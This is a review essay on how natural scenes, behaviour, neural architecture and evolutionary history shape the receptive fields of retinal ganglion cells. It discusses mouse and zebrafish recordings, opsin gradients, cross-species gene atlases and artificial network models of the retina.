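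*Zebrafish Retinal Ganglion Cells Asymmetrically Encode Spectral and Temporal Information* reports that destroying zebrafish's ultraviolet cones sharply reduces prey capture in larvae and adults. Some hunting remains, perhaps because other circuits in the same patch of retina respond to bright objects at longer wavelengths. In *Characterization of postsynaptic glutamate transporter functionality in the zebrafish retinal first synapse*, the experimenters held a larva's head still and showed it a single ultraviolet dot about the size of a paramecium. The dot triggered hunting movements, and the response depended on the dot's intensity.

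These experiments show that the cells matter for hunting, but not that hunting shaped them. The statistics of the water could have done so instead, because bright ultraviolet dots are also part of the scene. The dots fill very little of the image, however, so a code that gave every part equal weight would probably devote little capacity to them, which favours the behavioural explanation. To settle the question, someone would have to calculate the most informative code for the fish's ultraviolet surroundings and check whether it lacks these specialisations.

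The same difficulty arises with a cell that Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024) describe in *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*. They showed isolated mouse retinas five-second clips of outdoor scenes, filmed in the green and ultraviolet light that mouse cones detect, and recorded from 8,388 cells. They then trained an artificial network to predict the ganglion cells' responses. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.48 with the recorded responses, against 0.38 for a simpler linear model. For each model cell, they adjusted random clips step by step to find the clip that should excite it most.

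For one type of cell, whose function was in dispute, the best clip was unusual because green light dimmed while ultraviolet light brightened. Further recordings from real cells confirmed this preference. Outdoors, the same change occurs when a mouse's gaze crosses the horizon from ground to sky, and this type detected the crossing more reliably than any other. Höfling and colleagues suggest that these cells help the mouse choose how to react to other things it sees, such as an approaching shape that grows larger.

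That role is a proposal, since an isolated retina can't show what a mouse does with the signal. The cell's preference also depends on the scenes, because a change from green to ultraviolet marks the horizon only if ground and sky differ in colour. The cell may signal the horizon because the mouse's behaviour needs it, and use this colour contrast because of the statistics of the scene.

### Simulated eyes with different tasks

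Animals in nature have many tasks at once, but researchers can assign simulated animals one at a time. Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) did this in *What if eye...?*. Their animals could turn and control their forward speed in a world with simulated physics. In the navigation task, they had to move quickly through a maze without hitting its striped walls. In the detection task, they had to find food among three balls in an open space. The food differed from the "poison" only in the rotation of a fine pattern on its surface.

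Every population began with animals that had one eye containing one photoreceptor. In each generation, the program created animals with mutations that could add or remove eyes and photoreceptors or move the eyes around the head. It trained a new neural network for each animal by rewarding success at the task, then used the most successful designs to produce the next generation. Tiwary and colleagues ran each task five times.

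| | Navigation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Typical eyes after 50 generations | Seven, spread around the head | Two, facing forwards |
| Photoreceptors in each eye | 4, in a row | 225, in a 15 by 15 grid |
| Total photoreceptors | 28 | 450 |
| Main advantage | Wide view | Fine detail ahead |

In a third task, tracking, the balls moved. Tiwary and colleagues used all three tasks to study how eye sharpness and network size affect performance. A larger network reduced errors only if the eyes also became sharper, and detection needed sharper eyes than navigation or tracking.

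Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist who did not work on the simulation, said it "much more closely approximates how biology really works" than older simulations that treated vision in isolation, as reported in MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) applies a similar approach to the number and tuning of opsins, but presents it as a way to test hypotheses rather than a replay of history.

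Tiwary and colleagues attribute the difference between the two eyes to the task, but the tasks also took place in different scenes, a striped maze and an open space with patterned balls, which have different image statistics. The program also let navigating animals add photoreceptors only along a horizontal row. A cleaner comparison would put the balls in the maze and reward one population for speed and another for finding food. The simulation is about where eyes sit and how many photoreceptors they have, so it is only indirect evidence about the code that ganglion cells send to the brain.

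Another of their experiments is evidence that construction matters. Starting from the eyes that had evolved for detection, they first let only pupil size change. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which gave sharp but dim images. When mutations could also shape a lens, wide pupils returned and the images were both sharp and bright. The task and the scenes were the same in both cases, so the eyes differed because evolution had different parts available.

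### What an eye inherits

Evolution can only modify existing eyes. Baden points out that some birds and primates share a habitat and much of their way of life but have very differently built retinas, because their evolutionary histories differ. If scenes and behaviour alone determined the code, these animals should have similar retinas.

Primate colour vision shows how inheritance affects a later adaptation. Early mammals had lost two classes of cone. When some primates later benefited from better colour vision, a duplicate of the gene for the red opsin gave rise to a green one. Apart from the opsin, the red and green cones are the same at the molecular level, so the retina could not easily wire them differently. Baden argues that midget cells can carry a colour signal without such selective wiring. Near the centre of gaze, each midget cell receives signals from so few cones that it almost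 inevitably gets more from one class than the other. Primates probably already had midget cells for seeing fine detail. An atlas of retinal cells from 17 species traces them to a type that other mammals share.

The parts of an eye may also be much older than their present use. Bee photoreceptors, for example, suit flowers well but seem to have evolved before them. A good match between an eye and its surroundings therefore does not prove that the surroundings shaped it.

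Space in the optic nerve and energy for spikes limit the code too. Mammals usually send fast and slow signals, and colour and brightness, through different ganglion cells. This saves energy because each cell can fire rarely. Most bird ganglion cells respond to both brightening and dimming. The response to dimming is fast and carries almost no colour information, while the response to brightening is slower and carries colour. Because each fibre combines two messages, birds need fewer fibres but more spikes. Baden suggests that birds may be able to sustain the extra spikes because their neurons use less energy per spike.

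These accounts are plausible, but biologists worked them out after seeing the results. History is also an easy explanation for any feature that looks poorly suited to its surroundings. Primates recovered some of their lost colour vision and dolphins did not, but the general principle that evolution modifies what it inherits would not have predicted which lineage would do so. An experimental test would have to change the inherited construction while keeping everything else the same.

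### The same images with a narrower nerve

Lindsey and colleagues carried out such an experiment with artificial networks. Each network had a simulated retina and a simulated brain, trained together to sort small grey photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten categories, such as horses and trucks. The retina had two layers. The brain had between zero and four convolutional layers, followed by two layers that classified the photograph.

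The units in each convolutional layer form channels, each of which applies one small filter at every position in the image, much as a ganglion cell type covers the whole retina. The model retina's first layer and each convolutional layer of the model brain had 32 channels. Lindsey and colleagues varied the number of channels in the model retina's second layer, which represents the optic nerve. They trained ten networks of each design from different random starting weights. To find a unit's receptive field, they calculated how slightly brightening each pixel of a blank image would change the unit's response.

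The simulated retina mostly developed striped edge detectors when it had 32 output channels. When it had four, two or one, it developed round receptive fields with a centre and a surround, and the edge detectors appeared in the first layer of the simulated brain instead. Mammals have the same order, with round fields in the retina and edge detectors in the visual cortex. A typical edge detector in the model combined signals from cells whose round receptive fields lay along the edge, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed for real brains.

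A likely reason is that a retina with many channels can have a separate detector for each orientation. If it has only one channel, a detector for vertical stripes would miss horizontal ones, while a round receptive field responds equally to all orientations. The brain, with its 32 channels, can then separate the orientations.

Two other versions of the network helped identify which part of the design mattered. In one, Lindsey and colleagues added a second narrow layer to represent the relay between retina and cortex. Round fields appeared in both narrow layers, and edge detectors appeared only where the network widened again. In the other, each retinal cell could have its own filter, so the number of cells was limited but the number of types was not. Round fields still appeared, and the cells separated into on and off groups.

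The term "bottleneck" is slightly misleading for the model's optic nerve, which is narrow only compared with the layers around it. A single channel has as many outputs as a CIFAR-10 photograph has pixels (32 × 32, or 1,024), whereas the human eye has more than a hundred photoreceptors for each ganglion cell. Widening after the narrow layer also seems to be essential, because networks with no convolutional layers in the model's brain had retinal fields of inconsistent shape.

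### The depth of the simulated brain

Lindsey and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the brain and measured how much processing the retina did. They first tested how linear its responses were. A linear cell adds up the brightness of points with fixed weights, as in the formula *c* − *ks*, while a nonlinear cell can respond to something more specific, such as a particular pattern anywhere in its receptive field. They then tested how well they could reconstruct the image from the retina's output, and how easily a linear classifier could use that output to separate the categories.

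With a narrow output, the retina became more linear as the brain became deeper. With one channel and the deepest brain, a linear formula explained 90 per cent of the variance in the retina's responses. These retinas preserved more of the image, but the categories were harder to separate in their output. Retinas attached to shallow brains discarded more of the image and did more of the sorting into categories. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a retina with few output cells has to balance passing on the image against extracting features, and that it has to extract more when few layers follow.

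This could reconcile Lettvin's findings in frogs with Barlow's theory of efficient coding. Frogs have small brains and specialised detectors, whereas in primates fairly linear midget cells make up about half of all ganglion cells and over 95 per cent of those in the central retina. Lindsey and colleagues predict that species lie along a range between the two, depending on how much brain they devote to vision.

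The features changed when the layout changed, even though the images and the task stayed the same. This is the most important point for the argument from eyes to networks, because it means that inputs alone do not determine features, at least in networks of this kind.

The evidence about animals is weaker. Primates also have nonlinear cells, including parasol cells, so they differ from small-brained species in the proportion of such cells. The model was not given moving images, although most known feature detectors respond to movement, and its narrow retinas had at most four cell types. Lindsey and colleagues call for recordings of complete ganglion cell populations in different species responding to the same natural scenes.

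Round receptive fields also have more than one possible cause. Atick derived them from natural scenes, noise and a limit on wiring. In 2011 Karklin and Simoncelli obtained them by adding noise and a penalty on firing to an efficient code. Lindsey and colleagues added both to a network with a wide output, but its fields stayed striped. Because different models produce round fields, finding them in a real eye is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

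A later test supports the effect of depth. In *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, Slapik (2025) trained networks with two to five layers on the colour version of CIFAR-10, ten at each depth. First-layer filters were more selective in the two-layer networks than in deeper networks, responding strongly to a few images or to one category. A linear classifier also identified the categories more accurately from the first layer of the two-layer networks, while a nonlinear classifier did better with the deeper networks.

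Slapik reports differences only between two-layer networks and all the deeper ones, so the results don't establish a steady trend from two layers to five. More filters in the first layer made the filters more selective, and more categories made them less selective, so the task mattered as well as the layout. Slapik used the same photographs and kind of task as the original experiment, so the effect may depend on them. Slapik also did not test the narrow output.

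### Colour opponency under the same limit

Harris, Mihai and Hare did test it with colour images, in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020). They trained 2,490 networks in nine settings, using nearly the same design as Lindsey and colleagues. They measured each cell's response to a black image and then to every hue on the colour wheel. They counted a cell as colour-opponent if some hues raised its response above its response to black and others lowered it below that level.

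When the narrow layer had one output channel, nearly all its cells were opponent. In wider layers, up to half were not. The most common opponent cells contrasted green with magenta. Deep networks with narrow outputs mostly had simple contrasts like this, while shallow networks with wide outputs developed more complex tuning to particular hues. Harris and colleagues suggest that a narrow layer increases the need for an efficient colour code. But the effect of the narrow layer also changed when they changed the images.

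| Training images | Colour-opponent cells in the narrow layer |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearly all, at the narrowest setting |
| CIFAR-10 with red, green and blue channels randomly swapped | Very few |
| Photographs of house numbers | Fewer, with only a slight increase as the layer narrows |
| ImageNet | Increase at the narrowest settings, but fewer overall |
| Natural scenes in six categories | Many more than with ImageNet |

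Swapping the colour channels at random made colour an unreliable guide to the category, and most of the opponent cells disappeared. Cells that compared different parts of the image remained. House numbers can be read without colour, which may explain why networks trained on them developed fewer opponent cells. The ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the networks identified only 5 to 20 per cent of the images correctly.

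In another test, Harris and colleagues shifted every hue by 90 degrees. The preferred hue of some cells moved by the same amount, from orange-red to green, so their tuning came from the images. The more common opponent cells still preferred hues at the extremes of the red, green and blue channels. The network's input channels thus limit the colour contrasts it forms, much as an animal's cones do. A narrow output encourages opponency in these networks, but only when the images and the task make colour useful.

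### Tasks and limits in the same formula

A defender of efficient coding can accept most of this evidence, because the general formula for the best code already includes scenes, tasks and limits. Młynarski thinks the behavioural and informational views are easy to reconcile, since a neuron that signals any useful feature has to convey some minimum number of specific bits. The imaginary hawk cell, for example, is efficient if only bits about hawks count.

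In one version of this idea, the valuable information is what helps predict what comes next, and Palmer and colleagues found in 2015 that ganglion cells encode such information efficiently for moving bars. In another, cells signal how surprising their input is, and may differ because their predictions differ. The networks of Lindsey and colleagues also fit this idea, with correct classification as the objective and the architecture as a constraint.

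The objection is that a theory with so many adjustable parts predicts less. In the earlier example, the receptive field that conveys 10 bits for 4 units of energy is better than the one that conveys 8 bits for 1 unit if λ is below two thirds, and worse if λ is above two thirds. A researcher who finds either one in an animal can call it optimal by choosing λ afterwards. The choice of objective, which Młynarski calls critical, allows even more freedom.

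The original theory, in which only the amount of information counts, is easier to refute than versions that add tasks and limits, but it explains less. Baden and colleagues concluded in 2019 that theories of the original kind account for basic features of the retina but not for its full diversity within and between species. Adding tasks and limits may close this gap, but this explains the neurons only if researchers determine the additions independently of those neurons.

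That is feasible for some limits. For example, biologists can measure how much energy a spike uses in birds and in mammals, and calculate whether combining two messages in one fibre is worthwhile for each group. The value of a behaviour is harder to measure. In the mouse example, the hawk cell was the better choice because the penalty for missing a hawk was 5,000 units. If the penalty were less than 500, the ground cell would be better, and the true figure for a wild mouse would be very hard to establish.

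## Does the code change across one eye as the scene changes?

Two species that see different scenes usually also differ in ancestry, brain and way of life, so it is hard to tell what made their retinas differ. Two parts of one retina are easier to compare. The lens turns the image upside down, so when a mouse stands in a field, the lower part of its retina sees the sky and the upper part sees the ground. Both parts grow from the same genome and serve the same brain, so neither ancestry nor brain size can easily explain any difference in their ganglion cells' receptive fields.

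Behaviour could still explain differences between parts of one retina. A mouse's predators often come from above, so the cells that receive light from the sky serve a different purpose from those that receive light from the ground. Sedigh-Sarvestani and Fitzpatrick (2022), in *What and Where*, add that an animal's own movements affect what each part of the retina receives. When the animal runs forwards, for example, the scene moves across the eye in a pattern that varies across the retina. Even so, comparing parts of one retina keeps far more constant than comparing species does.

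### Filming the mouse's view

Ordinary photographs are a poor record of what a mouse sees, because one of its two cone opsins absorbs ultraviolet light best and the other absorbs green. Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Natural environment statistics in the upper and lower visual field*, filmed mouse habitats in both colours through a fisheye lens. Abballe and Asari (2022), in *Natural image statistics for mouse vision*, used a narrower view to reduce distortion. Their camera split light between an ultraviolet sensor and a green one. They placed it on the ground in the central Italian countryside and collected 232 pairs of images over several seasons.

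They compared 100 pairs taken looking up with 117 taken looking down. The upward views were brighter and mostly showed dark branches against the sky. In these views, contrast was higher in ultraviolet than in green, and distant points resembled each other more in ultraviolet. Both differences reversed in the downward views of grass and flowers. The statistics of a mouse's surroundings therefore depend on where it looks and on which opsin detects the light.

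The images only approximate what mice see. Abballe and Asari took them in daylight, although mice are mostly active at night, and did not include movement or the blur of a mouse's optics.

### Three predictions

Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues used these images to predict how ganglion cells should vary across the retina (*Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, 2023). They created a horizon by joining randomly chosen upward views to randomly chosen downward ones. Signal power was high in the sky and low on the ground, with a sudden drop between them. If photoreceptor noise is the same everywhere, the signal-to-noise ratio follows the same pattern.

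Their model cell is a linear filter. Its response *r* to a patch of image is the sum of the brightness of each pixel, plus noise, multiplied by a weight φ. The best receptive field is the set of weights that minimises

$$L(\phi) = \big\langle |r_t| \big\rangle_t + \lambda \sum_i \phi_i^2\, d(i).$$

The first term is the average size of the response over all patches, which penalises signalling. The second is a locality constraint, in which *d*(*i*) is the squared distance of pixel *i* from the pixel with the largest weight. A weight three pixels away is therefore penalised nine times as much as an equal weight one pixel away, and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Setting every weight to zero would avoid both penalties, so Gupta and colleagues required the squared weights to add up to one.

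They trained the model on 50,000 patches, each 27 pixels square, and found a separate best field for each level of noise. To imitate the horizon, they dimmed the lower half of every patch. The results gave three predictions:

- Surrounds should become stronger, relative to centres, from the ground to the sky.
- Centres should become smaller in the same direction.
- At the horizon, the upper half of the surround should be stronger than the lower half.

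The first two follow from the effect of noise on the best filter, which Atick and Redlich had already derived for changes in light level. The third is new, and an invented example shows why it makes sense. Suppose a cell predicts the brightness at a point from one neighbour above and one below. Brightness at each of the three points has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with brightness at the other two, and each neighbour's signal has added noise with a variance of 0.1. The best weight is then 0.45 on each neighbour. If the signal from below falls to a tenth of its power while the noise stays the same, the best weights become 0.71 above and 0.41 below, so the cell relies more on the neighbour with the clearer signal.

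### The recordings

Testing these predictions required receptive fields from a large area of retina. Gupta and colleagues isolated 11 retinas from mice whose ganglion cells contained a protein that glows when a cell is active. To map each cell's receptive field, they projected a flickering checkerboard onto the retina and averaged the patterns that came before the cell's responses. They shifted the checkerboard by small random steps to get finer detail than the size of its squares allowed. Of the 37,086 cells they recorded, 31,135 had clear receptive fields.

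Gupta and colleagues stained six of the retinas for ultraviolet opsin, which is densest at the bottom, to find out which way up each had been in the eye. In these retinas, surrounds grew stronger and centres smaller from the top, which sees the ground, to the bottom, which sees the sky. Neither property changed much from side to side. A band of cells with lopsided surrounds crossed the upper retina, 0.7 to 0.9 millimetres above the optic nerve. When the researchers converted retinal positions into directions in the outside world, the band lay on the horizon.

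A different mixture of cell types in each region could have produced the same trends. Gupta and colleagues tested this by sorting the cells into ten groups based on the time course of their responses, and found all three trends in every group. A change in mixture is therefore an unlikely explanation, although some groups contained more than one type. The glowing protein also marked only about 40 per cent of ganglion cells and missed most of the large alpha cells.

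A more serious weakness of the isolated-retina experiments is that Gupta and colleagues mapped the fields with ultraviolet light, to which the upper retina is much less sensitive. The band of lopsided fields also lay where ultraviolet opsin falls off steeply, and a cell there would respond more strongly to ultraviolet light on one side of its surround even if its wiring were symmetrical. The opsin gradient may be how the retina produces the predicted fields, but it could also make the fields differ more from one another in ultraviolet than they do in ordinary light.

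Gupta and colleagues partly answered this concern by recording from three awake mice. They recorded from the ends of ganglion cell axons in the superior colliculus, a part of the brain that helps direct gaze, and balanced ultraviolet and blue-green light to match an overcast day. The mice's eye movements blurred the fields horizontally, so they analysed only the vertical profiles. Across about 10,000 usable fields, surrounds again grew stronger and centres smaller with elevation. The lopsided surrounds now extended over much of the visual field rather than just a band. They point out that brightness also changes gradually above the horizon, which would favour some asymmetry there, and conclude that the opsin gradient cannot be the only mechanism.

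Other properties of the code may vary much less. *Spatial biases in visual feature representation of mouse dorsal lateral geniculate nucleus* (Cha, Rangel Olguin and colleagues, 2026) examined preferences for the width, orientation and direction of stripes, and for how fast the whole screen brightened and dimmed. These preferences varied modestly across the visual field in axons from the thalamus, the relay between retina and cortex, but weakly or not at all in the retina. The retinal result for stripe width is surprising, because smaller centres should make cells prefer finer stripes. In the thalamic axons, the preference for fine stripes was strongest near the eye's optical axis, rather than simply increasing towards the sky.

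### Brightness rather than scenery

In the model of Gupta and colleagues, every cell learned from the same mixture of upward and downward views, with each patch adjusted to the same average and variance. Only the amount of noise and, for the horizon, the brightness of the lower half changed. The model therefore doesn't compare a retina adapted to the sky with one adapted to the ground, and the differences between its predicted fields don't come from the branches, clouds and grass in the scenes.

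A second set of images supports this reading. Gupta and colleagues repeated the calculation with photographs of the African savanna and got the same predictions. This shows that the result is robust, as they argue, but also that the details of a mouse's habitat matter little to these predictions, provided that nearby points resemble each other and the sky is brighter than the ground. The predictions depend mostly on the signal-to-noise ratio. Brightness is part of what an eye receives, so the input still has an effect, but that is a much weaker claim than that retinas adapt to the particular content of their scenes.

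Without the model's locality constraint (λ = 0), the best field is a striped edge detector like those in the visual cortex. The round shape of the predicted fields therefore comes from a limit on wiring, and the signal-to-noise ratio determines how that shape varies across the eye. A retina without this limit might adapt to the same brightness gradient with quite different features.

In its favour, the model had little freedom to fit the recordings. Its predictions concern the direction of each change, which depends on relative rather than absolute noise, so Gupta and colleagues did not need to know how noisy a mouse's photoreceptors are. But the direction of a change is easier to predict correctly than its size. Gupta (2024), in *Visual Adaptations to Natural Statistics*, notes that small centres would also help a mouse spot a distant bird of prey, so a behavioural account predicts one of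 the same trends. The lopsided surrounds at the horizon are better evidence for efficient coding because the need to detect predators does not obviously explain them, but the opsin boundary could distort this result more easily than the others.

### The opsin gradient

Most mouse cones contain both ultraviolet and green opsin, in proportions that change across the retina. Ultraviolet opsin dominates in the lower part, which sees the sky, and green opsin dominates in the upper part, which sees the ground. Two attempts to derive this arrangement from natural scenes reached opposite conclusions, even though it seems an obvious adaptation to sky and ground.

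Baden, Schubert and colleagues (2013) argued in *A tale of two retinal domains* that the gradient is close to optimal. They found that cones dominated by ultraviolet opsin, which face the sky, respond better to dark contrasts. Dark contrasts are more common than bright ones in the sky but not on the ground.

Abballe and Asari considered how widely contrasts vary. By the reasoning Laughlin applied to the fly, a sensitive cell suits a narrow range of contrasts. Cones dominated by ultraviolet opsin are the more sensitive kind, so they should sample the part of the scene where ultraviolet contrast is low, which in the photographs was the ground. Fewer cones are also enough to record a scene when neighbouring points are more alike. In the sky, neighbouring points were more alike in ultraviolet than in green, so that part of the scene should need fewer ultraviolet cones than green ones. In the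 mouse, however, the ultraviolet cones sample the sky and outnumber the green cones there.

These results are compatible, since one concerns the balance of dark and bright and the other concerns range and correlation. But they expose a weakness in the theory, because if a researcher can choose which statistic to optimise after seeing the retina, almost any arrangement will match one of them. Abballe and Asari suggest that the gradient may serve behaviour, such as detecting predators against the sky, or may be a by-product of how the retina develops. *The immunological subtypes of cone photoreceptors in mouse and primate retinas* reports that ultraviolet opsin also varies from side to side, with a gradient about half as steep as the vertical one, which doesn't fit a purely vertical explanation.

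If the gradient is an adaptation to an open horizon, species without a clear view of the horizon should lack it. Gupta and colleagues cite forest mice, whose opsins are evenly spread, as support. The claim goes back to *Different patterns of retinal cone topography in two genera of rodents*, a 1994 study in which Szél and colleagues compared *Mus*, the genus of the house mouse, with *Apodemus*, the genus of the wood mouse. But the two genera also differ in ancestry, a confound that studying one eye was meant to avoid. According to Abballe and Asari, even within *Mus*, some species lack the gradient and others have no ultraviolet cones.

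The deer mouse of North America also lacks the gradient. Arbogast, Glösmann and Peichl (2013), in *Retinal Cone Photoreceptors of the Deer Mouse Peromyscus maniculatus*, found that fewer than 2 per cent of its cones contain both opsins. They suggest that because the animal climbs, the horizon moves around in its visual field and no part of the retina always sees the sky. This is plausible, but it came after the observation, and other species are harder to explain:

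| Animal | Usual surroundings | Opsin gradient |
|---|---|---|
| House mouse | Open ground and buildings | Yes |
| Deer mouse | Varied, often climbs | No |
| Mongolian gerbil | Open steppe and semi-desert | No |
| European mole | Mostly underground | Yes |
| Cururo, a Chilean rodent | Mostly underground | Yes |

An open view of the horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for the opsin gradient. The gerbil has a clear view of the horizon, but *The Mongolian gerbil as an advanced model to study cone system physiology* describes an even distribution of opsins in its retina. The mole and the cururo seldom see the sky, yet Gupta and colleagues list both among the animals with more ultraviolet-type opsin in the lower retina. Both species may have inherited the pattern from ancestors that lived above ground.

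### Colour above the mouse and below the fish

Mice seem best equipped to compare different cones, and so to see colour, in the part of the retina that receives light from the sky. Nadal-Nicolás, Kunze and colleagues found in *True S-cones are concentrated in the ventral mouse retina* (2020) that up to 30 per cent of the cones there have only ultraviolet opsin. Abballe and Asari assumed that these cones were spread fairly evenly.

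The bias also appears in the brain. In *Asymmetric distribution of color-opponent response types across mouse visual cortex*, Franke, Cai and colleagues (2024) showed three awake mice a central spot and a surrounding ring that flickered independently in ultraviolet and green. About a third of the 3,331 neurons they analysed in the primary visual cortex were colour-opponent in the centre of the receptive field. These neurons were most common in the part of the cortex that represents the sky. Many of them responded when green brightened and ultraviolet dimmed, and in a simple model this combination helped detect dark shapes against a noisy daytime sky.

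When Franke and colleagues applied the same analysis to existing recordings from retinal ganglion cells, colour differences accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in the responses of the cells' receptive-field centres, compared with 33 per cent in the cortex. The brain must therefore combine retinal signals in a way that strengthens the contrast between colours.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether scenes alone could produce such a bias. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and then reconstruct them, on their films of mouse habitats. Colour-opponent filters appeared when they trained it on views of the upper visual field but not the lower one. The network's design and objective stayed the same, so the images must have caused the difference. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, they trained their model on sky and ground separately.

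It is unclear how far the result applies to other footage. Qiu and colleagues found that ultraviolet and green contrasts diverged mainly in the upper visual field, but Abballe and Asari found differences between the two colours in both halves, and these differences varied more in the lower half. Abballe and Asari concluded that their images could not explain why the mouse's colour circuits face the sky. The two groups filmed different places with different lenses, and both the amount of colour and its position depend on what is in view.

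In *Zebrafish Differentially Process Color across Visual Space to Match Natural Scenes*, Zimmermann, Nevala and colleagues (2018) measured the light in the zebrafish's shallow-water habitat and recorded from the retinas of larvae. There was little colour above the fish and much more along the horizon and below. Similarly, the retina processed the overhead view mostly without colour and had many colour-opponent circuits for the horizon and the lower field. In mice, the bias towards colour is in the upper field. The distribution of colour in the two habitats might predict this difference, but a general rule that vertebrates need colour to watch for predators above them would not.

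Part of the zebrafish retina is specialised for hunting, so the match between scene and code is not perfect evidence that visual input shapes the code. *Zebrafish Retinal Ganglion Cells Asymmetrically Encode Spectral and Temporal Information* (Zhou et al., 2020) reports one group of ganglion cells found only in this part, called the strike zone. These cells give a sustained response to bright ultraviolet light, which suits them to detecting prey. The scene may therefore explain where colour processing is concentrated, and hunting may explain the exception in the strike zone.

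### Evolved or acquired

Two parts of a retina could differ because of inheritance or because each part adjusted to what it had seen. Adjustment over minutes probably doesn't explain the gradient that Gupta and colleagues found. Their checkerboard had the same brightness and contrast across the retina, so cells that simply adapt to recent light should have become more alike during the recordings.

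Lifetime experience is harder to rule out as a cause of the gradient. The mice were laboratory animals, and those that supplied the isolated retinas were 5 to 12 weeks old. They probably never saw a sky or a natural horizon, which favours an inherited gradient. But most laboratory rooms have ceiling lamps, and a cage lit from above is also brighter in its upper half than its lower half.

The retina's development suggests that inheritance plays a large role. Arbogast and colleagues found that nearly all cones in young deer mice contain ultraviolet opsin at first. Green opsin starts to appear about seven days after birth, roughly a week before the eyes open, and most cones then switch to it. House mice start similarly, but many cones in the lower retina keep making mostly ultraviolet opsin. Thyroid hormone helps control the switch. In albino deer mice, which have a mutation in a pigment gene,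 60 to 90 per cent of cones keep both opsins. A change in one gene can alter the opsin pattern across most of the retina, although albino eyes also let in more stray light.

The horizontal cells that link photoreceptors are a likely source of the difference in surrounds. Gupta describes work by Spinelli and colleagues (2024) showing that the upper retina has fewer of these cells, with wider branches and more extensive electrical connections. Such a network should produce the weak, diffuse surrounds that Gupta and colleagues recorded there. Because horizontal cells act near the start of retinal processing, changing them could affect many ganglion cell types at once. Gupta thinks the retina adapted over evolutionary time, but we can't tell from the anatomy alone whether genes or early experience produced the difference.

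Raising animals in altered light could help show whether experience or inheritance sets the gradient. Jeffery, Darling and Whitmore, in *Melanin and the regulation of mammalian photoreceptor topography* (1994), mapped the photoreceptors of ferrets, including some reared in reduced light. But dimming a whole room doesn't change which half of an animal's view is brighter. A better test would be to raise mice from birth with a brightly lit floor and a dark ceiling. If their strong surrounds and small centres developed in the upper retina instead of the lower, experience would be setting the gradient. If the usual pattern remained, the gradient would be largely inherited, and evolution under a bright sky would be a more likely cause than anything an individual mouse had seen.

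## Do ganglion cells differ between species as habitat predicts?

Comparing two parts of one mouse's retina keeps ancestry constant, but the argument from eyes to networks depends on differences between species that match their habitats. To test for such differences, researchers first have to know which cells correspond across species. A cell's shape and responses are poor guides because they may have adapted to the habitat. The genes active in a cell give more independent evidence.

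### Matching cells by their genes

*Evolution of neuronal cell classes and types in the vertebrate retina* (Hahn, Monavarfeshani and colleagues, 2023) compared gene activity in the retinas of 17 species. Thirteen were mammals: humans, two monkeys, four rodents, three hoofed animals, a ferret, a tree shrew and an opossum. The other four were a chicken, a lizard, a zebrafish and a lamprey. For each species, the researchers counted the RNA copies of thousands of genes in individual cells and grouped cells with similar counts into clusters. They treated each cluster as one cell type or a few closely related types.

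Cells of the same class resembled each other across species. A mouse's bipolar cells, for instance, were more like the bipolar cells of other species than like the mouse's own ganglion cells. Matching individual types was harder, because the bipolar cells of mammals at first grouped by species. Hahn and colleagues therefore looked for orthotypes, groups of cell types from several species that share gene expression:

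1. They took at most 200 cells from each cluster, so that common types would not dominate.
2. They kept only genes with exactly one counterpart in every species compared. The 13 mammals share 6,693 such genes.
3. They used a program that finds similar cells in different species and removes the differences that separate one whole species from another.
4. They grouped the combined cells again without using the original cluster labels. Each new group was an orthotype.

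This produced 14 orthotypes of bipolar cell. The mouse's 15 bipolar types each fell into a different one, except for two rare and similar types that shared one. Across mammals, 172 of 190 bipolar clusters (91 per cent) fell mainly into a single orthotype. Ganglion cells formed 21 orthotypes, and 329 of 408 clusters (81 per cent) fell mainly into one of them. Several clusters from one species can belong to the same orthotype, so these high percentages do not show that all mammals have the same types. The mouse, for example, has 45 ganglion cell types by gene expression, more than twice the number of orthotypes.

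The variation between species grew along the path from the photoreceptors to the optic nerve:

| Class | Types in each species | Types per orthotype within a species (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Photoreceptors | 3 to 4 | 1.00 ± 0.05 |
| Horizontal cells | 1 to 2 | 1.10 ± 0.25 |
| Bipolar cells | 14 ± 2 | 1.13 ± 0.44 |
| Ganglion cells | 29 ± 10 | 1.62 ± 1.39 |

Hahn and colleagues conclude that natural selection acts most strongly on the retina's output. This fits the idea that habitats shape ganglion cells, but greater variation can also arise where selection against change is weak. Some of it may come from the method too. When they varied how finely the program divided the cells, the number of bipolar groups stayed between 16 and 21, while the number of ganglion cell groups ranged from 26 to 46. (The published totals are lower, presumably because they merged similar groups.)

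### The midget cell's relatives

Midget cells are the clearest example of a cell type that species share but have in very different proportions. Hahn and colleagues estimate that they make up more than 80 per cent of human ganglion cells, though Dacey (1993) estimated about 45 per cent at the edge of the retina. In most other species studied, no single type exceeds about 10 per cent. Midget cells had seemed unique to primates because nobody had found a counterpart in other animals.

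In the new analysis, ON midget, OFF midget, ON parasol and OFF parasol cells each fell into a different orthotype. These orthotypes also included the mouse's four types of alpha cell. The two sustained alpha types, which keep firing while a stimulus lasts, matched the midget cells. The two transient types, which fire briefly when the stimulus changes, matched the parasol cells. The midget match was unexpected because alpha cells are among the largest ganglion cells in the mouse, and the sustained types make up only about 2 per cent of all its ganglion cells.

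Several facts that were not used to match the cells support the pairing. Paired cells respond to the same change in light, either brightening or dimming, and for a similar length of time. Their branches lie in corresponding layers, and they receive signals from bipolar cells of the same orthotypes. Hahn and colleagues also tested 432 sets of four mouse types whose responses were already known, and the four alpha types matched the primate cells best. When they tested all 3,575,880 ways of pairing four of the mouse's 45 types with the primate cells, the alpha types came second, behind a set that made no biological sense.

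Every mammal in the sample had counterparts of midget and parasol cells, so primates probably inherited both types from the common ancestor of mammals. Midget cells changed in size and number, and their share of ganglion cells is roughly 40 times larger in humans than in mice. Selection is the most likely cause of such a large expansion, because each extra cell needs energy and space in the optic nerve, and small, closely packed cells give sharper sight. But this is an inference from what the cells do, since a gene atlas cannot measure how much an animal gained from having more of them.

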